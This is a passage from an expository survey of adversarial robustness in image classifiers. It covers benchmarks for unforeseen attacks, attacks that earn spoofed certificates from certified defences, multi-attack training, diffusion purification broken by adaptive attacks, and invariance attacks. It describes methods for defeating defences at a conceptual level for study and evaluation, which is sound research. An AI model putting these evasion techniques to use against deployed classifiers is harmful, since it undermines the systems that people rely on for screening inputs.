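All five use the model's gradient. Optimised snow fools models more often than heavy random snow even though its flakes are fainter.

Accuracies under different attacks aren't directly comparable, because a given amount of fog may be much harder to see through than a given amount of warping. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each model with specialists. For an attack *A* at strength ε, the reference value ATA(*A*, ε) is the best accuracy that adversarial training against *A* itself achieves. The score of a model *M* against *A* covers six strengths:

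$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

If a model's six accuracies add up to 120 percentage points and the specialists' add up to 300, its score is 40. The benchmark's overall score, mUAR, is the average of these scores over the six attacks. Testing at a wide range of strengths matters, since one model trained against L2 changes seemed to resist elastic warping at low strengths but failed at high ones.

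Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one attack at one strength. The budgets below are in intensity levels on a 0–255 scale. An L2 budget of 2,400 lets an attacker change every value by about six levels.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity | Score against L2 | Score against unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
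| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

A moderate amount of L-infinity training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks, but beyond that the model overfitted to the norm. As the budget rose from 4 to 32, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. Over the same range, the score against unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8 and the score against L2 attacks fell by almost half, which testing only against L-infinity attacks would have missed.

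Part of the fall could come from lower accuracy on clean images, since a model that misclassifies those will also misclassify snowy ones. But this can't be the main cause, because the L2 model with a budget of 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy and still scored 50.5.

On average, the best L2 model was still only about half as robust as specialists, and L2 training barely helped against fog. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, gave some protection without any adversarial training. It raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

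### The enlarged benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a revision under the same title in October 2023, with 19 attacks, eight of which count towards the score. JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor remain from the 2019 version. The four new ones draw rings like wood grain over the image, imitate a display glitch by shifting colours within horizontal bars, overlay coloured polygons, or reduce parts of the image to coarse blocks. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It is calculated without comparing a model to specialists, so UA2 scores look much lower than the 2019 ones and aren't comparable with them.

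| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under L-infinity PGD, 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training at ε = 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
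| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ResNet-50 is an older network design, and the others are newer and mostly larger. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails on every image under the L-infinity attack, yet its UA2 is nearly twice that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, has the highest score. So a model can do well on this benchmark without being robust in the ball. This is consistent with the containment argument, because an attacker who can only add snow or polygons can't reach most points in the ball.

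Kaufmann and colleagues, like Kang and colleagues, recommend L2 training as the stronger starting point, but the revised figures support this less firmly. Nearly all of the L2 model's lead comes from the JPEG attack, where it keeps 39.7% accuracy against 6.9% for the L-infinity model. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averages 10.2% and the L-infinity model 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, with 50 million generated training images, the two kinds of training reached 51.2% and 51.5%.

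The revision also doesn't test the decline that Kang and colleagues found at high budgets. UA2 rose with every increase in the L-infinity budget, from 6.4% at 2/255 to 10.0% at 8/255, the largest budget tried. In the 2019 results, the score began to fall clearly only above that level.

### Genuine certificates for wrong labels

A certified defence proves that the label is constant throughout a ball, so its guarantee doesn't depend on which perturbations an attack found during training. But an attacker can still choose a perturbation outside that ball. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for altered images that a certified model both mislabels and certifies. They call these certificates "spoofed", although the mathematics behind them is correct.

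Their Shadow Attack has no norm limit. It looks for the change δ that makes the model's loss, minus three penalties, as large as possible:

$$\text{loss}(x+\delta) - \lambda_1\,\text{Shift}(\delta) - \lambda_2\,\text{Roughness}(\delta) - \lambda_3\,\text{Tint}(\delta)$$

*Shift* grows as the average change in each colour channel grows. *Roughness* grows when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts. *Tint* grows when the red, green and blue channels change differently. The λ constants weight the penalties. Together the penalties favour smooth, colourless patches of light and shade, like a shadow across the picture. Such a change can be very large in any L*p* norm without looking like noise.

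The attacked image must also receive a certificate, which under randomised smoothing requires the model to give the same label to a large majority of the image's noisy copies. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore searched for a change to the image that made the model give the same wrong label to 400 noisy copies. They tried every possible wrong label on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. On ImageNet, they tried only ten to save computation.

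The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet validation image on which the smoothed model had not abstained. The table compares the average certified L2 radius of the altered images with that of ordinary images. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise the defence adds.

| Dataset and noise level | Ordinary images | Altered, mislabelled images |
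|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a larger certificate was, if anything, a sign that an image had been altered. But on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, altered images earned clearly smaller certificates than ordinary ones, despite the paper's general statement that the spoofed radii were larger on average. The limited choice of wrong labels may explain part of that difference.

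The attack also worked against CROWN-IBP, a certified defence for L-infinity changes that tracks the range of possible values through the network. Across nine small CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 8/255, an average of 33% of the altered images were certified with a wrong label, while only 28% of ordinary images were certified with the right one. Ghiasi and colleagues argued from example images that the changes were hard to notice, but didn't measure this with human raters.

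The guarantee holds for each of these images, since the model gives the same wrong label everywhere within the certified radius *R*. It doesn't cover the attacker's original image, which the defender never sees. If the model labelled the original correctly, the original must lie farther than *R* from the altered image.

Certified accuracy on a test set is still meaningful because it counts only images whose true labels are known. But a certificate on an unlabelled input doesn't show that the input is trustworthy. A website that automatically approved uploads with large certificates would also approve adversarial images that have them.

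### Robust models in 2025 and 2026

Newer evaluations test defences outside their training norm more systematically. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares design choices on six datasets under 23 types of perturbation, including L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks and ordinary image corruption. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 30 existing defences against attacks in four norms, whichever norm each defence had trained on. These are some of their results, measured on 1,000 images per model with their strongest combination of attacks. On CIFAR-10 the budgets are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, and on ImageNet they are 40, 3 and 4/255.

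| Model | Trained against | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cui et al. | L-infinity | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Rade et al. | L-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Rade et al. | L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Jiang et al. | L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhong et al. | L0 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, Chen et al. | L-infinity | 8.1% | 4.8% | 45.3% |
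| ImageNet, Debenedetti et al. | L-infinity | 36.1% | 25.6% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet, Singh et al. | L-infinity | 40.7% | 31.3% | 51.3% |

For the two ResNet-18 models, which come from the same research group, training against L2 instead of L-infinity lowered L-infinity robustness by 13 points and raised L1 robustness by 39 points. The model by Cui and colleagues was one of the two best in the pool at the standard L-infinity budget, but it correctly classified fewer than one in ten images under the L1 attack.

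The ImageNet results show that the training norm alone doesn't determine robustness to other attacks. All ten ImageNet models were trained against L-infinity attacks, but under L1 five of them kept between 32% and 41% accuracy, while the other five kept about 8% or less. An L-infinity leaderboard can't show which group a model belongs to. For example, the models by Chen and by Debenedetti have almost the same L-infinity accuracy, yet one keeps 8% under L1 and the other 36%. Scionis and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, and their pool mixes architectures and training recipes.

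*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) examines more directly what L-infinity training leaves exposed. It tests L1 attacks with a fixed total budget and a cap on how far any single pixel value can move. The cap had little effect against models without adversarial training. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255 or lower, because it could spread its changes over more values.

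They then tested two L-infinity-trained XCiT models, a type of vision transformer. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the leading L1 attack had to change some values by more than 64/255, the loosest cap they tried, to keep 95% of its success. The argument about the ball predicts this, since training against many small changes should remove the errors that small changes can reach and leave those that require large ones. The results for a second attack, SLIDE, were mixed. It kept 95% of its success with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 4/255 on ImageNet. SLIDE was also much weaker on ImageNet to begin with, fooling the model on 6% of images compared with 21% for the leading attack.

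Models can overfit to the size of the ball as well as its shape. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, with all existing defences, a model tuned for one perturbation budget performs worse at others. The usual remedy is to train and maintain a separate model for each budget, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of budgets.

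## Can one defence cover many kinds of attack?

A defender usually runs a single model against an attacker who can choose among norms, rotations, recolourings and many other changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that, compared with their L-infinity score, their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Defenders have tried training on several attacks, training on one very broad attack, updating the model as new attacks appear, and cleaning each input before classification.

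### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied two ways to train on a list of attacks. Both run every attack on the list against each training image. The "max" strategy then trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. They correspond to two ways of scoring a model. If *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the sets of allowed changes and *R* is the error rate under attack, then

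$$R_{\max}(f) = R(f;\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n), \qquad R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R(f;\, S_i)$$

*R*<sub>max</sub> is the risk against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each image. The corresponding accuracy, called union accuracy, is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

Both strategies rely on future attacks coming from the list, and the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the list's length. They also need a fast attack for every entry. PGD is slow in L1 because the steepest L1 step changes only one pixel value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh therefore devised SLIDE, which changes all the values with the largest gradients at once.

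### A problem where one model can't resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh then asked whether one model could resist every attack on such a list even in principle. They used a toy problem from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

- The strong feature *x*₀ equals *y* with probability *p*₀, and −*y* otherwise.
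- Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean η*y*, where η = α/√*d* and α is a constant.

With α = 2 and *d* = 10,000, η is 0.02, so a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of all the weak features has a mean of 200*y* and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

Suppose one attacker has an L-infinity budget of 2η (0.04 here) and another has an L1 budget of 2. The L-infinity attacker can barely move the strong feature but can move every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. The sum of the weak features then averages −200*y*, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 2.3% of the time. The L1 attacker can change that sum by at most 2, which hardly matters, but can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. So a classifier can resist the L-infinity attacker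 by using only the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by using only the weak ones.

No classifier can resist both attacks. Suppose the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak features of an input labelled +1, and the L1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input labelled −1. Both altered inputs then have the strong feature of a +1 input and the weak features of a −1 input. They follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite labels, so a classifier that answers +1 on a share *q* of them is right on a share *q* of the first attacker's inputs and 1 − *q* of the second's. The same argument holds with the labels reversed, so the accuracies under these two attacks always add up to 100%. Their average is 50%, which a classifier could match by always answering +1.

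Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity noise paired with small rotations and shifts. In their model, the features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of *N* positions. A classifier that ignores those positions has to rely on weak features, which noise can overwrite. With 49 positions (shifts of up to three pixels each way), some classifier has under 10% error for each attack alone, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two.

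These attackers have just enough budget to reverse one kind of evidence, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged that real data are far more complex. Not every pair of attacks conflicts. Sun and colleagues found that stronger L-infinity training made models more robust to flow attacks, but tended to make them less robust to rotation.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The trade-off was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained some models, called specialists here, on one attack each, and others on several. In the table, the "ceiling" is the accuracy of the weakest specialist against its own attack. A model that only matched every specialist could not exceed it. A mixing attacker uses a fraction of one attack's budget and the remaining fraction of the other's on the same image, for example by combining a smaller rotation with fainter noise.

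| Attacks | Clean accuracy, "max" | Union accuracy, "avg" | Union accuracy, "max" | Ceiling | "Max" against a mixing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L-infinity, L1, L2 | 97.2% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% | not tested |
| MNIST: L-infinity, rotation and shift | 98.9% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10: L-infinity, L1 | 91.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10: L-infinity, rotation and shift | 93.1% | 65.2% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |

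Models trained on several attacks had higher union accuracy (accuracy when the attacker can use any of the attacks) than every model trained on only one. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the model trained only on L-infinity attacks kept just 16.4% accuracy once L1 attacks were allowed. Training on both norms reduced clean accuracy only slightly further, to 91.2% for the "max" model, compared with 92.0% for the L-infinity model and 95.7% for an ordinary model. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets were fairly small (4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1).

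The weak result for three norms on MNIST is partly due to the threshold that models learn from L-infinity training. A filter that ignores pixel values below 0.3 has zero gradient for a black pixel until the pixel passes that value. An L1 or L2 attacker could succeed by pushing a few pixels far past 0.3, but a zero gradient can't guide an attack there. The gradient-based attacks used in training therefore failed, and the model appeared to resist L1 and L2 changes that it hadn't learned to handle. Tramèr and Boneh exposed the weakness with attacks that use only the model's predictions. Training on L1 or L2 alone seemed to produce real robustness.

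The last column of the table shows a bigger problem with relying on a list of attacks. Training on each attack separately doesn't cover their combinations. Mixing two norms barely helped the attacker, but mixing noise with rotation lowered accuracy by almost ten points for the CIFAR-10 model and more than twenty for the MNIST model.

Progress since then has been slow. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares six ways of training on a mix of norm-bounded and other attacks. On CIFAR-10, all six had average accuracy under attack between 51.2% and 52.1%, and clean accuracy between 82.9% and 85.3%. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each input to a suitable combination of expert networks, reports a union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity of 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods. Its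 union accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 18.23%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* also describes the gains from new training objectives, larger models and ensembles as limited.

### Training on one broad attack

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm ball in adversarial training with a ball in LPIPS, the neural-network distance used in their perceptual attack, instead of adding more attacks to the list. At each step, perceptual adversarial training (PAT) searches for an image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original that raises the loss, then trains the model on that image. A full search is slow, so the training attack skips the final projection and sometimes exceeds the distance limit. This would make it unfit for testing but does no harm in training.

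Laidlaw and colleagues explain why one LPIPS ball can cover several attacks. Noise, warping and recolouring that people find equally noticeable have similar LPIPS sizes, so a ball of moderate radius can contain them all. Their L*p* sizes differ so much that defending against an L*p* ball large enough to contain them all would ruin the model.

PAT has two versions. One measures distance with the network being trained, so the distance measure changes during training. The other uses a fixed copy of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Neither version was trained on any of the attacks in the union columns. Those columns cover L-infinity, L2, flow and recolouring attacks on CIFAR-10, and the same attacks plus JPEG attacks on the ImageNet subset.

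| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, union | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| All tested attacks, "max" | 84.0% | 21.4% | not run | not run |
| PAT, own network | 82.4% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 27.8% | 75.7% | 25.5% |

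On CIFAR-10, PAT with its own network only matched the model trained on all four attacks, but it did so in a quarter of the training time and without training on any of them. PAT with AlexNet did better but lost 23 points of clean accuracy. It was 64.5% accurate against flow attacks, compared with 53.9% for the model trained specifically on them. PAT's large lead on the ImageNet subset is less certain because "max" training required too much computation to run there.

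PAT is based on the assumption that future attacks will make changes that are small as measured by LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a bright sticker is outside its scope. Even within that scope, their strongest perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model to 9.8% and that of the best ImageNet model to 2.4%.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared these approaches by testing 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types were L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, flow, recolouring, perceptual attacks, elastic warping and two JPEG attacks. For each of the 180 combinations of type and strength, they divided the model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on that attack alone, and multiplied by 100. A model's average score is the mean of these 180 values, and its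 worst-case score is the lowest.

The best average score was 67.76, from a model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, with extra data. Its clean accuracy was 88.87%. A model trained on L2 attacks alone, with a million generated images, scored 65.44 and had 91.79% clean accuracy. So training on three norms instead of one raised the average score only slightly.

The best worst-case score was 3.30, from a version of perceptual training with 72.47% clean accuracy. Since no specialist can be more than 100% accurate, that model labelled at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The worst-case score depends on only one of the 180 tests, so it is harsh on a model that fails at only one high strength. But all 16 models did worse than random guessing on at least one test. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist,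 and no model scored above 38.48 on elastic warping.

Choices that help against a single norm didn't always help against a range of attacks. In further experiments with perceptual training by Dai and colleagues, smaller networks generally scored higher than larger ones. Extra generated data raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

### Updating a model when a new attack appears

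*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the defender can prepare for every attack in advance. The defender trains on the known attacks, deploys the model, and retrains it briefly whenever someone publishes a new attack. This assumes that the defender learns of the attack, can reproduce it and can tolerate some damage in the meantime.

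The main difficulty is that a model trained against a new kind of attack can lose robustness to earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 model trained on L2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy against them, but only 45.5% after ten further passes through the training data on flow attacks alone. Adding a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's scores reduced this loss, and L2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

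Their theorem explains why it should help. For each of two attacks, take the greatest L2 distance that the attack can move the scores of an image, and average it over *n* images. Call these averages *A*₁ and *A*₂. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the model's losses under the two attacks, and *L*₁ is the larger, then with high probability

$$L_1 - L_2 \le M\,(A_1 + A_2) + D$$

*M* limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and *D* is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images *n* grows. The bound includes a term for each attack. Training can directly shrink the term for a known attack, but the term for an unknown attack may not shrink with it.

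The researchers introduced L2, flow, L-infinity and recolouring attacks in turn, and compared the updated models with models trained on all four from the start.

| Method (CIFAR-10) | Clean | Average over four attacks | Union | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, "max" | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, "avg" | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
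| Updates, "max" over known attacks | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Updates with the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

The penalty raised clean accuracy by four points over plain "max" updates in the same total time, but slightly lowered union accuracy. Updating was much faster than "max" training from scratch, which a defender would also have to repeat for each new attack. But training from scratch gave better results on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

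### Cleaning the input with a diffusion model

Purification adds random noise to the input, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an unmodified classifier. The noise should hide the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model should then return a natural-looking image. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes this as moving the altered image back onto the manifold of natural images. The method doesn't use a norm, so it seems to protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it assumes that the noise hides whatever the attacker did and that the attacker can't adapt the attack to the purification step.

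Testing that second assumption is difficult, partly because a purifier runs the diffusion model dozens of times, and storing every intermediate result for an exact gradient takes too much memory. Attackers therefore used shortcuts such as BPDA, which treats the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA works against blurring or JPEG compression, which alter a picture only slightly, but works poorly against diffusion models, which make larger changes even to clean pictures. The random noise is also an obstacle, because a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. MultiRobustBench excluded defences with random steps for this kind of reason.

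*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned early results on purification because the attacks used had often been designed for adversarially trained models. *ADBM* (2024) then tested DiffPure, a leading purifier, with a stronger adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence. The attack recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, which saves enough memory to compute the exact gradient, and averages gradients over many noise draws. DiffPure's accuracy was 45.83% under this attack and 90.49% on clean images. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the 45.83% figure as evidence that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of purification.

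Much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests models with the random steps fixed and known to the attacker, and concludes that the models mostly evade the attack's direction and have little ability to remove the perturbation. The 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities likewise finds that purifiers seldom restore the original image.

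Purification also lowers clean accuracy, and the amount of noise controls the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name, shows that a longer diffusion process reconstructs clean images less accurately, while a shorter one makes the attacker's gradient easier to compute.

Attacks outside the norm ball have been the most effective. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, uses LPIPS to guide smooth, low-frequency changes to an image. Diffusion models struggle to remove these changes because they resemble natural variation. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. TARO's own purifier kept substantially higher accuracy, but it is too new for other groups to have attacked it much.

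Simpler cleaning methods have the same weakness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy by three points. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the compression, but 8.3% against one who could optimise through it. Both figures under attack are rough because the test covered only 60 pages.

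### The best results on unseen attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of union accuracy. They trained each CIFAR-10 model on a single attack and tested it on twelve, including the eight main attacks of ImageNet-UA. The best model was trained on L-infinity attacks with a penalty on how far random noise moved its scores. Its accuracy was at least 26.6% against each attack and averaged 51.6%, but its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under all twelve attacks, was only 8.36%, because different attacks fooled it on different images. Without the penalty, union accuracy was 1.31%, but clean accuracy was 85.5% rather than 78.0%.

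Union accuracy is higher when it covers fewer attacks. Another of their models, trained only on L2 attacks with the penalty on attacked scores, kept 31.3% accuracy against L2, L-infinity, flow and recolouring attacks together, with 89.4% clean accuracy. PAT's 27.8% on CIFAR-10 covers the same four types, but the L2 attacker had twice the budget in that test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. PAT's 32.5% on the ImageNet subset is still a strong result, since its training included none of the five attacks tested. DINOv2's 27.7% on ImageNet-UA, which uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes, is an average, so its union accuracy can only be lower.

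## Can any distance separate harmless changes from harmful ones?

Perceptual training made models more robust to unseen attacks than L-infinity training did, because a perceptual ball matches human vision more closely than an L*p* ball does. A perfect distance would place every harmless change, meaning one that keeps the input's true label, within some radius and every change that alters the label outside it. Norms fall far short of this, partly because of how they behave in high dimensions.

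### Converting one budget into another

For an input with *n* values, the L-infinity and L2 sizes of a change δ limit each other:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The two sizes are equal when only one value changes, and differ by a factor of √*n* when all values change by the same amount. When *n* = 2, the factor is 1.41, so the defender's choice of norm hardly matters. For a CIFAR-10 image, *n* = 3,072 and the factor is 55.4.

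| Images | *n* | L-infinity budget | Longest L2 change it allows | L2 budget in common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3 |

The longest changes sit at the corners of the L-infinity ball, but typical points are also far from its center. If each CIFAR-10 value moves by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, with ε = 8/255, the L2 length is about ε√(*n*/3) = 1.00 and barely varies from one draw to the next. Almost none of the L-infinity ball's volume therefore lies within the L2 budget of 0.5, although that L2 ball extends about 16 times as far along each axis. In two dimensions, by contrast, a disc that just fits inside the square covers 79% of it.

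A robustness guarantee covers fewer changes when a defender converts it from one norm to another. For example, robustness to every L2 change of up to 0.5 implies robustness to L-infinity changes of only up to 0.009, or 2.3 intensity levels.

None of these numbers depends on what the picture shows. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One change, with an L2 length of 24.3, was nearly imperceptible. The other, with a length of 23.2, removed the tennis ball and left a strawberry. They acknowledged that the example is slightly unfair because the original showed both objects. Still, a model that gives the original's label to everything within an L2 distance of 24.3 must call both altered pictures a tennis ball.

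### Changes that the model misses

The second edit is an invariance attack. With *f* for the model and *c* for the true label, it reverses the usual conditions:

- Ordinary attack: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*), while *c*(*x′*) = *c*(*x*). The model is too sensitive.
- Invariance attack: *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), while *c*(*x′*) ≠ *c*(*x*). The model is too invariant.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Some of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet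 classes. The network's error rate (29.5%) was close to an ordinary ResNet-18's (30.4%), and a gradient-based version of the attack worked on a standard ResNet-152.

One explanation for why a network can keep its answer after a large change to the input is that the usual training loss rewards it for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using the rest. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies such changes and describes whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them as an open question.

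### Ten coordinates the classifier can't see

The 2018 attack could replace the whole picture. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues moved to limited changes, starting with a synthetic problem in which a classifier must tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier computed the length of the first 490 coordinates, ignoring the last ten, and compared it with a threshold about midway between the two classes.

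This classifier is almost always right on random points, because the ten coordinates it ignores hold only about 2% of a typical point's squared length. But an attacker can take a typical inner point and stretch those ten coordinates until the whole point has length 1.3. Their combined length grows from about 0.14 to 0.84, an L2 change of 0.70. The point now lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier still labels it "inner".

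Ordinary attacks work only in the other direction. An attacker can slide an outer point along its sphere, shrinking the 490 visible coordinates and stretching the ten hidden ones, until the visible length falls below the threshold. An inner point can't be pushed over the threshold this way, because its total length is only 1. Someone who tested the inner sphere with ordinary attacks alone would find the classifier perfectly robust there.

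### Redrawing digits inside the ball

For real images, Jacobsen and colleagues chose MNIST, where many researchers thought robustness in the norm ball was nearly solved. Their L0 attack, which tries to change few pixels, didn't use the target model at all:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Search the training digits with other labels, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size, for the one that differs from it in the fewest pixels.
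3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the original, and use an image generator to score which result looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The last two steps removed changes that didn't affect the digit's identity, which halved the number of altered pixels. The median attack changed 25 of the 784 pixels. The simpler L-infinity attack blended the digit towards one from a chosen class, changing no pixel's value by more than 0.3.

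Forty people then labelled original and altered digits. In the table, a label counts as agreed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image chose it.

| Attack (100 images each) | Agreed on a new label | Agreed on the original label | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 48 | 34 | 18 |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 |

The most popular answer differed from the original label on 55 images in the L0 set and 21 in the L-infinity set. The researchers tested several models on those images. On the L0 set, an undefended model agreed with people 54% of the time, and a model designed to resist L0 changes agreed 38% of the time. On the L-infinity set, every model gave the original label to every image, with a single exception. The undefended model failed there too, so these results show that the defences didn't help, but not that they did harm.

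### Robust and certified models

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the larger follow-up, reported that defences against ordinary attacks lowered accuracy on invariance attacks. The most striking example was an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. It agreed with human labellers only about 60% of the time on digits altered automatically within that radius, and 12% of the time, about as often as guessing, on digits altered by hand.

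The certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer throughout the ball, so if people see a 3 at the centre and an 8 elsewhere in the ball, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. A stronger guarantee at the same radius would only make this error more certain.

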